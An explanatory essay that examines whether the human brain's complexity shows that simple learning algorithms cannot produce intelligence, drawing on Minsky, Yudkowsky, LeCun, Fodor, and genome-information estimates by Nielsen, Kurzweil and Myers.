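# Does the complexity of the human brain show that simple learning algorithms cannot produce intelligence?

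## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The complexity argument is that the human brain is very complex, so simple learning algorithms cannot produce intelligence in machines. A learning algorithm is the rule by which a system changes itself in response to experience. Most of today's prominent AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are made by applying a small number of such rules to very large amounts of data, so the argument matters for what those systems are and what their successors could become. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have each argued that intelligence needs many specialised parts.

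Intelligence here means the ability to solve a wide range of problems, including new ones. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) has a similar definition, the successful pursuit of general goals in varying contexts. Consciousness, which means having experiences, is a separate matter, because a machine might solve every problem a person can without feeling anything.

Few people write the argument out in full. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

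1. The human brain is intelligent, and it is very complex. It has tens of billions of neurons, hundreds of distinct regions and learning mechanisms that neuroscientists only partly understand.
2. The brain's intelligence depends on that complexity, and anything else of comparable intelligence would need comparable complexity.
3. Complexity of this kind has to come from design, whether by evolution or by engineers. A simple learning algorithm cannot generate it, however large the system and however much data it receives.
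4. Therefore no simple learning algorithm, run at any scale, can produce intelligence.

Hardly anyone disputes that the brain is complex, but people disagree about the two middle premises. Intelligence may not need comparable complexity, either because much of the brain's complexity has little to do with intelligence (some of it keeps cells alive and regulates breathing) or because a simpler mechanism could do the same job. A simple rule, given enough experience, may also be able to build up the necessary complexity by itself.

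People also draw different conclusions from the same starting point, often without noticing. One is the impossibility claim in step 4. A weaker one is the difficulty claim, that a simple learning algorithm is unlikely to produce intelligence or is a long way from doing so. A third is the claim about current AI, that the systems now in use are not intelligent.

An appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, titled *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, has examples of both the impossibility and difficulty claims. It describes people so impressed by the variety of human thought that they think a simple algorithm for intelligence must be impossible. The appendix rejects that inference because planets, comets and tides also seemed hopelessly varied until Newton explained them all with one law. But it also expresses doubt that anyone will ever find a program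 of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence. It closes with a remark the mathematician Jack Schwartz made during a heated debate in the 1980s, that some of the developments under discussion might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

A single counterexample would refute the impossibility claim. The difficulty claim is a judgement of probability, so evidence can only make it more or less likely. It also implies nothing about the present, since unlikely things can still happen early. The impossibility claim supports the claim about current AI only with the extra premise that today's systems are the products of simple learning algorithms and little else. The claim about current AI could be true even if the impossibility claim were false, because today's systems might have the wrong layout or data and later ones might not.

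### The brain in figures

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all from men between 50 and 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that this small sample gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of about 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he could find that used the same counting method examined five women between 71 and 84, and its interval is about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap, though age, brain weight and laboratory technique are all candidates. Goriely could find no clear study behind the older figure of 100 billion, which *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* uses. The evidence supports "tens of billions" but nothing more precise.

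About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another, are much more numerous. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* reports an average, across five young men, of 164 trillion in the neocortex alone, which makes up most of the human cortex. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives a similar total, 150 trillion, and about 7,000 synapses per neuron. According to AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, the 7,000 figure applies only to the neocortex, so multiplying it by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives the wrong total.

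*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) describes a map of one cubic millimetre of cortex, roughly a millionth of a brain, that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. The fragment held about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* puts the number of neurons at about 16,000, which gives an average of more than 9,000 synapses per neuron.

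The number of regions depends on how finely anatomists divide the brain. *A probabilistic histological atlas of the human brain for MRI segmentation* (2025) presents NextBrain, an atlas with 333 regions outlined on about 10,000 slices from five brain hemispheres.

### Four things that can be complex

These numbers describe an adult brain, after decades of growth and learning. The complexity argument is about what it takes to produce such a brain, and in that context "complex" can describe at least four different things. Each has a rough counterpart in an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights.

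| What is complex | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| The finished system | Every cell and connection of the adult brain | The trained network, weights included |
| The inherited design | Cell types, layout and innate circuits that develop under genetic control | The architecture: how many units there are and how they connect |
| The learning algorithm | Plasticity rules, by which activity changes the strength of synapses | Usually some form of gradient descent |
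| The learned content | What experience has left in the synapses | The trained weights |
| (Where the learned content comes from) | A lifetime of experience | The training data |

The comparison between brains and artificial systems is inexact. For instance, a brain inherits its plasticity rules along with its layout, whereas an engineer chooses the architecture and learning algorithm separately. Many researchers also list the objective, the measure of success that training is meant to improve, as a separate component.

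The four can differ greatly in size within one system. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which nobody can summarise. They explain the difference by where the information comes from. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but no similarly short set of rules is known for Go. Everyday knowledge is even harder to reduce to rules. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. These facts don't follow from a principle, and it is unlikely that anyone is born knowing them. A system has to learn them from the world one by one, so whatever stores them will be complicated even if the learning rule is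 simple.

Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, in that their rules of development and learning are far easier to understand than the resulting wiring. They are reasoning by analogy, and other researchers see more complexity in the brain's starting point. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, though he also holds that the genome is too small to specify the wiring. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, suggest that the brain pursues many objectives, which vary between regions and change as it develops. If so, the way the brain learns would itself be fairly complicated.

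The argument's opponents do not have to believe in a blank slate either. *Towards Machine Intelligence* (Rocki, 2016) describes a theory that combines a single general-purpose learning algorithm with a rough initial architecture and a small library of innate circuits.

One can measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits in the shortest recipe that specifies a thing. A weakness of this measure is that the length depends on the system that interprets the recipe. A 100-line program relies on a programming language, and often on software libraries, that themselves have very long descriptions. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) treats complexity as a property of the interpretation rather than of the thing. That seems too strong here, because a page or two of code is still much shorter than millions of weights when the interpreter is held fixed.

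The idea of a simple learner that becomes complicated through experience dates from the beginning of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that writing a program to hold a convincing human conversation would take about sixty people fifty years. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is "something like a notebook as one buys it from the stationer's", with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He called this a hope, and expected that experimenters would have to try one child machine after another, much as evolution does, though he thought they could go faster. He also left open how much to build into the machine, and considered a version that starts with a complete system of logic.

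### Gradient descent and language models

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces a measured error. The weights start out random, so the output is meaningless at first. Backpropagation determines which way to move each weight by computing how much it contributed to the error, layer by layer from the output back to the input.

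A network with only two weights can show the procedure. Suppose the input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 3. The middle unit gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 × 3 = 3. The right answer is 2. The error, defined as half the square of the difference, is ½ × (3 − 2)² = 0.5.

Backpropagation begins with the output, which is too high by 1. The slope of the error for a given weight is the amount by which the error would grow, per unit of increase in that weight:

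- for the second weight, the overshoot times the signal coming in, 1 × 1 = 1;
- for the first weight, the overshoot times the second weight (through which any change must pass) times the input, 1 × 3 × 2 = 6.

Gradient descent then subtracts a small fraction of each slope from its weight. With a fraction of 0.01, the second weight goes from 3 to 2.99 and the first from 0.5 to 0.44. The same input now gives 2 × 0.44 × 2.99, or about 2.63, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. Training repeats this over many examples. Real networks also put each unit's total through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. That function would make no difference here because every number is positive. It is not yet known whether the brain does anything comparable.

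A large language model is a very large network of this kind that learns from text. Its basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible token. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

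In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed how little code this takes with microgpt, a single file of about 200 lines of plain Python that trains a tiny language model on people's names and then invents new ones. The model has 4,192 weights. According to a summary that xskill published with Karpathy's guide to the program, about a minute of training on a laptop lowers the error from 3.3 to 2.37. Blind guessing among 26 letters and an end marker gives the correct character a 1 in 27 chance, which is an error of 3.3. An error of 2.37 corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 11. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes the comment at the top of the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency."

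The comment is slightly oversimplified. Commercial models have billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens, and much of the extra code does exist to make that affordable. But they also go through post-training, a later stage in which developers use new data and objectives, such as example answers and rewards, to change how the model behaves. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, describes post-training as a growing source of improvement. Language models in use today are therefore trained to do more than predict the next token, though gradient descent still adjusts their weights.

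### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for intelligence if nothing can be intelligent without it, and sufficient if it guarantees intelligence. The human brain's organisation is sufficient, but one working example cannot show that any part of that organisation is necessary, because other systems might work differently. The complexity argument assumes that anything as intelligent as the brain must be comparably complex. This is a claim about necessity, so it needs evidence beyond the brain's anatomy.

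*The neuroscience of transformers* describes the brain as an "existence proof" that large networks of relatively simple units, changing by local updates, can support flexible and powerful cognition. This does not refute the complexity argument, because a defender can agree that the brain shows such cognition is possible but deny that the brain is a network of this kind.

Trained machines offer a more direct test, within limits. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* claims that artificial networks can reveal which learning algorithms are "necessary and sufficient" for psychological tasks. The claim about sufficiency is reasonable. If a network learns a task, its learning algorithm was sufficient for that task, given that architecture and data. But this doesn't show that the algorithm was necessary, since a different one might have worked just as well.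 A network's failure is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in its size, architecture or training data, and changing any of these might let the same algorithm succeed.

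## Arguments that intelligence needs many specialised parts

Marvin Minsky made the best-known case for a mind with many different parts in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). The book grew out of a practical problem. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, Minsky recalls that each early AI program could do only one kind of thing. The chess programs, for example, could not read printed letters. Some people suggested combining the programs into a more versatile one, but nobody had a good idea of how to do it. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had already run into this problem in the 1960s, when they tried to build a robot that could see.

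Minsky's solution was to think of a mind as many small processes, which he called agents. He describes each as "mindless by itself" in his book's prologue, which Durusau (2013) reproduces in *The Society of the Mind*. One of his examples is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder only switches on three others, which choose a place to start, add a block, and check whether the tower is high enough. The agent that adds a block relies on others to find a block, pick it up and put it down. Together these agents build a tower, though none of them could do so alone.

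Minsky's theory differs from a neural network, which also has many simple units, because he thought the agents had to be very different from one another. The power of intelligence, he wrote, "stems from our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Push Singh notes that Minsky did not look for a universal method of inference or a unifying mathematical theory from which everything else would follow. Minsky's *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do* compares the brain to perhaps a hundred different sorts of computers, joined by thousands of specialised bundles of connections.

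Minsky's evidence was largely anatomical. In a reply to reviewers quoted in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions and nuclei (clusters of neurons) with significantly different architectures, and that many of them contribute to demonstrably different mental activities. He concluded that words like "intelligence" and "understanding" refer to complex assemblies of machinery.

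### Why evolution might not build simple minds

Anatomy shows that the brain has many parts but not why. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, offered a reason in "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" (1992). They argued that although physicists do well to prefer simple theories, studying an organism is more like taking apart an unfamiliar machine, in which very different components may work together to produce a result. They wrote that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to base its designs on simple and general principles. It keeps whatever worked, and a rule that solves one problem, such as choosing fruit, may be useless for another, such as choosing a mate.

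Cosmides and Tooby therefore expected the mind to contain a great many programs, each evolved to solve a particular problem. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that argues against this view, quotes a passage from evolutionary psychology that describes the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". The passage lists face recognition, foraging, mate choice, heart rate regulation, sleep management and watching for predators. The hypothesis that the mind consists mostly or entirely of such programs is called massive modularity.

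Several items on that list, such as heart rate regulation, have little to do with intelligence. The evolutionary premise also gives limited support, because evolution could lack a tendency towards simple designs without having a tendency against them. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* suggests that evolution should favour simple designs, because cells must copy every extra piece of genetic code each time they divide, which uses energy. Short genetic recipes are also much easier to find, since each additional bit doubles the number of possible recipes. The essay notes that these pressures are hard to quantify. Natural selection also doesn't try recipes at random, so the doubling exaggerates the advantage of short ones. Evolutionary theory alone doesn't settle how many specialised programs a brain should have.

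### Yudkowsky's supersystem

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002, published in print in 2007) builds on Cosmides and Tooby's work and applies it to AI. It is one of the clearest statements of the view that intelligence needs many parts. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is the complex expression of a complex set of principles, and that the search for a single essence of intelligence was central to AI's earlier failures.

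Yudkowsky describes the mind as a supersystem, a system of subsystems that depend on one another. He compares these subsystems to the heart, which evolved to supply the rest of the body with oxygen, not to perform a particular outside task such as running down prey. A person without a heart stops functioning altogether, rather than becoming slightly less efficient or less specialised. A missing part can likewise disable the rest of a supersystem, whereas a crowded zoo of separate programs for separate problems could lose the one for foraging and keep the others intact. Memory is a plausible example of such a part, since it is hard to see how anyone could plan or hold a conversation without it.

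Yudkowsky also explains how blind evolution could produce such complexity. Suppose an eye needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that each gene occurs independently in a fifth of the population. The chance that an individual has all five is (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A part that is useful only with others therefore can't spread until the others are common. Complicated organs evolve step by step, each step has to be useful when it happens, and the result is nearly identical across the species. Yudkowsky infers that AI researchers should ignore the small differences that make one person cleverer than another and account for the much larger store of machinery that separates a human from an amoeba.

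Yudkowsky calls the opposite approach "physics envy". Physicists become famous by finding a simple layer underneath a complicated phenomenon. AI researchers already know their bottom layer is ones and zeroes, but this helps them about as much as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms helps someone build one. Yudkowsky says that one AI project after another still took a single feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and expected everything else to follow from it.

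He also criticised neural networks. He accepted that, with enough computing power, one can train them on any problem where small improvements lead towards a solution. But he called this being "generically" rather than "generally" intelligent, and thought such an algorithm could at most be a useful tool within a larger system.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis was reasonable for AI up to 2002, but the failures he lists are weak evidence against simple methods in general. Those projects were limited to the computers and data of their time, and the failure of several attempts to build intelligence from a single idea doesn't show that all such attempts will fail. Yudkowsky notices the same flaw in the argument that intelligence needs senses because early attempts to build it without them failed. He says one could equally complain that nobody had succeeded in building intelligence that doesn't walk on two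 legs. He thought the case for specialised parts had to rest on a specific account of what each part does.

### The five levels

Yudkowsky's account has five levels, each built on the one below. He illustrates it by asking the reader to imagine a triangular light bulb. When he tried this himself, it took him less than a second to picture a glass pyramid with smoothed edges.

1. **Code** is what the programmer writes. The human equivalent is neurons and their circuits.
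2. **Sensory modalities** are systems such as sight and hearing. The visual system can be run in reverse, so to speak, to produce the mental picture of the bulb.
3. **Concepts** are reusable patterns that a mind draws from experience and stores. "Triangular" and "light bulb" are both concepts.
4. **Thoughts** are combinations of concepts that a mind puts together for the occasion, like "triangular light bulb".
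5. **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

To imagine a triangular light bulb, the mind has to pick out the triangle's shape rather than its colour or line width, turn that flat shape into a solid one, and round off the edges because sharp glass cuts people. Yudkowsky thought that AI's most damaging mistake was to program the top levels of thought directly and leave out the lower levels where this work happens.

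Yudkowsky illustrates the point with arithmetic. An ordinary processor adds two 32-bit numbers by working on the individual bits. Researchers who didn't know this might try to store every sum as a separate fact. Each number has 2³² possible values, so their table would need 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ entries, about 18 billion billion. They might conclude that addition requires a vast amount of common sense. Yudkowsky concedes that the analogy is partly unfair and that it doesn't prove real AI projects failed for this reason. The analogy also poses a problem for the complexity argument, because addition looks hopelessly complicated to the researchers only until they find the short procedure.

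One of Yudkowsky's more specific claims now looks doubtful. He was criticising semantic networks, in which a programmer represents knowledge as labelled symbols with links between them. He argued that if someone replaced all the labels with random names, nobody could work out which symbol had meant "hamburger" and which "chair", because the symbols have no connection to sight, touch or memory. A language model trained only on text starts in much the same position, since its tokens are arbitrary numbers, but it learns to use both words sensibly from the way they occur in an enormous amount of writing. So a system can do a good deal with words without having senses. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a trained network has layers of internal structure that semantic networks lacked, but the network acquired that structure in training, without a programmer having to design it.

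### What Yudkowsky did not claim

Yudkowsky denies that being a supersystem is the key to AI, since a system needs the right parts doing the right things, and he calls complexity for its own sake "worse than useless". He also denies that AI has to follow evolution's path. Evolution produced complicated animals without general intelligence long before it produced humans, but a designer can plan ahead and change several parts at once, so an AI project might start with a primitive general intelligence and improve it. He adds that "primitive" does not mean architecturally simple, and that even a very limited mind might need a tremendous amount of working machinery.

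Yudkowsky later became critical of the paper. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he writes that he had thought he was writing about AI when he was really writing about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. When Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, asked whether the design stayed too close to the human one, Yudkowsky answered that people probably couldn't build a completely alien mind because they wouldn't understand it. He came to see this as an excuse, and compares his mistake to that of people who suppose a flying machine needs feathers because they don't understand flight.

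By then he thought of intelligence as a kind of optimisation process, something that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. This definition describes what a system does and leaves open how many parts it has. *My Naturalistic Awakening* doesn't retract the claim that intelligence needs many subsystems. But in it he stops treating the human mind as the starting point, and much of the 2002 paper's support for that claim came from the human mind.

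### LeCun's modular design

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), proposed an engineering version of the same idea. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a system with six modules:

- perception, which estimates the current state of the world;
- a world model, which predicts what would happen after a given action;
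- a cost module, which scores how bad a predicted outcome would be;
- an actor, which proposes actions;
- a short-term memory, which keeps track of states and their costs;
- a configurator, which adjusts the other five to the task at hand.

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the result, and the cost module scores it. The actor then revises the actions to lower the predicted cost, repeating the process until the cost is low enough. The system carries out the first action, observes the result, and plans again.

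LeCun specifies in advance what each module does, and part of the cost module is permanently fixed, a little like pain or hunger in an animal. But most of what the modules contain is learned. Perception and the world model are neural networks that gradient descent can train. His proposal therefore implies that a single undivided network is the wrong architecture, but it doesn't imply that simple learning algorithms can't work.

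Engineers have built part of LeCun's design. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had no data from, by choosing the actions whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. It has perception, a world model and a very simple cost module, but no configurator, and LeCun leaves open how a configurator would learn to divide a difficult task into smaller ones. V-JEPA 2 is some evidence that a modular design can work, but it can't show that an undivided system would fail.

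### Whether different parts need different explanations

Michael Nielsen, who wrote *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, takes Minsky's evidence seriously. He adds to it the behaviours that evolutionary psychologists have found in every human culture, such as music, dance, swear words and the taboo on incest between mother and son. Together with the anatomy, these suggest that many specialised behaviours are wired into particular parts of the brain. But he doesn't think this rules out a simple explanation of the brain. The differences between regions might arise from common principles, which he compares to Newton's law of gravity.

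This is a good objection to the inference, but it gives no reason to think such principles exist. Nielsen says only that "perhaps" they do. Other researchers doubt it, including Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, who think the cortex relies on many different basic computations. Cosmides and Tooby would also reject the comparison with gravity, because planets have no parts that evolved to do different jobs.

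Another of Nielsen's examples, natural selection, avoids that difficulty. It is a simple process in which organisms vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some organisms leave more offspring than others. Yet it produced hearts, eyes and livers, which work in different ways and need separate explanations. Defenders of the complexity argument attribute the brain's complexity to evolution. If they accept that a simple process built the brain, they can't also hold that no simple process can build anything so complicated.

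People who think intelligence needs many specialised parts can still say that evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of organisms, and that no learning algorithm will have comparable resources. But then they are arguing that it is difficult for simple learning algorithms to produce intelligence, not that it is impossible. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves defended a claim of this kind when they argued from the brain's complexity that human-level AI is a long way off.

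### Fodor's objection to massive modularity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the idea of mental modules, but he thought that Cosmides, Tooby and their followers had taken it much too far. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he described modules as fast, automatic systems that each deal with one kind of information and have little access to what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after one has measured them, because the knowledge that they are equal doesn't reach the part of the mind responsible for vision.

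Fodor thought that perception and parts of language worked like this, but general reasoning did not. People deciding what to believe can draw on anything they know. A detective might solve a case by remembering something about tides or train timetables, and no one could have listed the relevant subjects beforehand. People also judge an idea by how well it fits everything else they believe, which a system with access to only one kind of information can't do.

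In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor raised another problem, about how modules get their inputs. If people have a module for detecting cheats in social exchanges, something must first recognise that a situation is a social exchange. Whatever does this must consider many kinds of situation, so it is less specialised than the cheat-detection module. If another module does it, the same problem arises for that module's inputs.

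Defenders of massive modularity have replied that modules don't need to be cut off from one another in Fodor's sense. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, define a module by the job it does, so two modules may share much of their information. This answers much of the objection but makes the theory more modest. Hardly anyone denies that different parts of the mind do different jobs, and learning could produce a part with a distinct job.

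Fodor's objection is important because the ability to solve new problems of many kinds depends on general reasoning, which is where he found the least sign of modules. But he was not a supporter of simple learning algorithms. He thought nobody understood how a machine could reason in this open-ended way, and he didn't expect neural networks to provide the answer.

### Who has to build the parts

Even if Minsky and Yudkowsky are right that anything intelligent must end up with many interdependent subsystems, the complexity argument also depends on the claim that learning can't produce those subsystems, so evolution or an engineer has to design them. The comparison with the heart makes this further claim easy to overlook, because hearts develop under genetic control, not through practice. But some specialised parts of the brain do develop through practice. People who learn to read develop a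 patch of cortex that responds strongly to written words, in roughly the same place in most readers. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so evolution has had little time to design a region for it.

Those who argue for many parts mostly accept that learning supplies some of them. Singh describes each person's society of mind as the product of genetic evolution, human culture and years of personal experience. Yudkowsky writes that nobody is born knowing about butterflies, and that a butterfly concept written by a programmer would be poorer than one learned from seeing butterflies. He wanted an AI to replace, as early as possible, any concepts its programmers had given it. In his account, even the human senses come partly from an initial pattern of cells, partly from a self-wiring process and partly from exposure to the regularities of the world. He thought programmers should directly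 build the equivalent of the senses and of other large parts, such as the memory system.

People on the other side also accept some inherited parts. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts evolved modules with learned ones and argues that learning produces all the significant mental algorithms. But, like the theory Rocki describes, it allows for some innate structure. It describes a brain with a built-in reward system and six main subsystems, including the cortex, the cerebellum and the hippocampus. It also acknowledges that anatomists find the same cortical areas in the same places in different people, which seems to favour evolved modules. The two sides disagree about how much of the mind's specialised machinery exists before learning starts.

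Yudkowsky's emphasis on interdependence does suggest one reason learning might be unable to supply the rest. If a part is useful only when several others already work, there may be no way to reach it through small improvements. Gradient descent could then get stuck, just as evolution would have if the parts of the eye had been useless until all of them were present. But gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network at each step, so several parts can develop together, and half-formed versions of them may already reduce the error a little. Which of these happens depends on the task, the network and the data, so it can't be determined by thinking about the structure of minds. Researchers have found subsystems in trained networks that no one put there.

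## How much brain design the genome can hold

Nearly everything evolution builds into a brain passes from parent to child through the genome, an organism's complete set of DNA. The size of the genome therefore limits how much specialised machinery a brain can have before learning starts. Each base pair in DNA can take one of four forms, so it can store two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Zador compares this to about an hour of streaming video.

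Michael Nielsen uses this limit in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* to estimate how complicated the brain's design could be. He starts with the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, because he guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie there. He puts the difference at about 125 million base pairs, and the rest of the calculation goes like this:

1. At two bits each, 125 million base pairs hold 250 million bits.
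2. Nobody knows how much of the difference affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half, which leaves 125 million bits.
3. English text carries only about one bit per letter, because so much of it is predictable. So 125 million bits are equivalent to 125 million letters, or about 25 million words, roughly 30 times the length of the King James Bible.

He compares this with a coarse description of the adult brain's wiring. Storing ten numbers for each of its 100 trillion connections would take about 70 quadrillion bits (7 × 10¹⁶), around half a billion times as much.

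Nielsen concludes that the genome can't list the brain's connections and must instead specify a broad architecture and some basic principles, which a large group of specialists could probably understand between them. He doesn't claim to have shown that a simple algorithm for intelligence exists, and the calculation falls far short of showing it, because thirty Bibles' worth of instructions could describe a great many specialised parts.

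### The same sum with complete ape genomes

The figure of 125 million base pairs comes from an early chimpanzee genome with many gaps, mostly in repetitive stretches that the technology of the time couldn't read. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025), Yoo, Rhie and colleagues filled nearly all of these gaps for six ape species, including the chimpanzee, and found more divergence than earlier studies had. Depending on the species, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in the genome they compared it with. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, so the figure for that pair is probably near the lower end of the range.

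The chimpanzee genome has 3.14 billion base pairs. If 12.5% of it has no match, the difference is about 390 million base pairs, or 780 million bits, and the brain's share, taken as half, is 390 million bits. If 27.3% has no match, the brain's share is about 860 million bits. Single-letter differences affect a fifteenth to a fifth as much sequence as the gaps do, and including them raises the upper figure to about a billion bits. This range is three to eight times Nielsen's estimate, so his description of the wiring is 70 million to 180 million times larger than the genetic difference, rather than half a billion times.

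Even the new range probably overstates the difference that matters. Yoo and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA, and repeats add little information because "repeat this stretch 500 times" is a short instruction. Some of the mismatch also comes from variation between individuals. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* therefore describes an alignment that includes several human genomes and other ape genomes, which lets researchers separate differences between species from differences among people.

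Even if all 6 billion bits of the human genome described the brain, they would fall short of Nielsen's figure by a factor of about 12 million, so the conclusion about wiring would still hold.

A bigger weakness is that the calculation estimates how much a chimpanzee's genome would have to change to produce a human brain, not how much information it takes to specify a human brain from scratch. The first amount can be much smaller than the second, just as changing a single number in a long program can transform what the program does. Nielsen acknowledges that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence may lie in what the two species share. For a complete specification, the relevant limit is the whole genome.

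### Kurzweil's estimate and Myers's objection

In 2010, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that removing redundancy would compress the genome from roughly 800 million bytes to about 50 million. He said about half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or "a million lines of code". Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes his conclusion that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears.

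Kurzweil's estimate that the genome can be compressed to 50 million bytes is optimistic. Yoo and colleagues classify 53% to 58% of the DNA in ape chromosomes, excluding the sex chromosomes, as repeats. Even if those repeats took up no space, the genome would still be about 350 million bytes, seven times Kurzweil's figure. His figure makes more sense as a guess at how much of the genome does anything useful. Geneticists often estimate that natural selection preserves around a tenth of human DNA, which would be 75 million bytes.

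The biologist PZ Myers objected to the whole approach in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He called the premise that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". He wrote that the genome is a collection of molecular tools, along with regulatory DNA that makes cells respond to their surroundings. He argued that a brain takes shape as a few hundred billion cells interact with one another and with their environment, so producing a brain from the genome would require simulating all of those interactions. One of his examples is RHEB, a small protein that helps control cell growth. Researchers could not work out its role from the sequence of its 184 amino acids and had to discover by experiment how it interacts with other proteins.

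According to Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He said he had used the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In his view, the genome limits the information in a brain before the brain interacts with its environment. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted that he and Myers then agreed that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining it. They still disagreed about whether the genome's size reveals anything about the brain's complexity.

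Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered by analogy that counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't reveal how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it. This is true, but it fits Kurzweil's position fairly well. Software enters a processor from outside, much as experience enters a brain, and Kurzweil meant his limit to apply only to the brain before experience. Myers also pointed out that the genome doesn't specify the unique shape of each pyramidal neuron (a common type in the cortex), but if so, these shapes aren't part of the inherited design.

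The two were partly using "complexity" in different senses. A program of a few lines can print a million digits of pi. The digits look complicated, but their description length is tiny because the program fully specifies them. In general, a result's description length can't exceed the combined length of the starting instructions, the process that carries them out and any information that comes in along the way. Development can turn a genome into something that looks far more complicated without exceeding this limit.

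Some of the information in a brain comes from random events during growth, which give even identical twins slightly different wiring. A full description of either twin's brain would have to include the details that differ, but both twins are intelligent, so intelligence can't depend on those details.

### Why description length depends on the interpreter

Myers had a better case against the million lines of code. A description is only as short as its interpreter allows. "Make a white sauce" is a complete instruction for a cook, but a robot that had never seen a kitchen would need many pages. Mathematicians express the relation between two interpreters, A and B, like this:

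L_A(x) ≤ L_B(x) + c

Here L_A(x) is the length of the shortest description of x that A can use, L_B(x) is the corresponding length for B, and c is the length of a program that makes A behave like B. Because c doesn't depend on x, it hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it could be larger than a description of 25 million bytes.

The genome is like a program whose interpreter includes a fertilised egg, the mother's body and the laws of physics. A gene specifies only the order of the amino acids in a protein. Physics folds the chain into its working shape, so the DNA doesn't have to encode the folding. To run a genome as software, a programmer would have to add the physics and a description of the egg. The programmer could instead write a different program that reaches the same result without simulating cells, but nobody knows how long that would be. A commenter on the Slashdot page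 makes a similar point about the tiny program that prints "Hello World", which contains no instructions for building the computer it runs on.

The interpreter probably doesn't contain much of the brain's design, though. The laws of physics are the same for brains and livers. The machinery of the egg is itself largely a product of the mother's genes, and very similar machinery turns other mammals' genomes into bodies without producing human intelligence. Nielsen's comparison of humans with chimpanzees benefits from this similarity. The two genomes have almost the same interpreter, so c nearly cancels out, and most of the inherited difference between the brains has to come from the difference in DNA.

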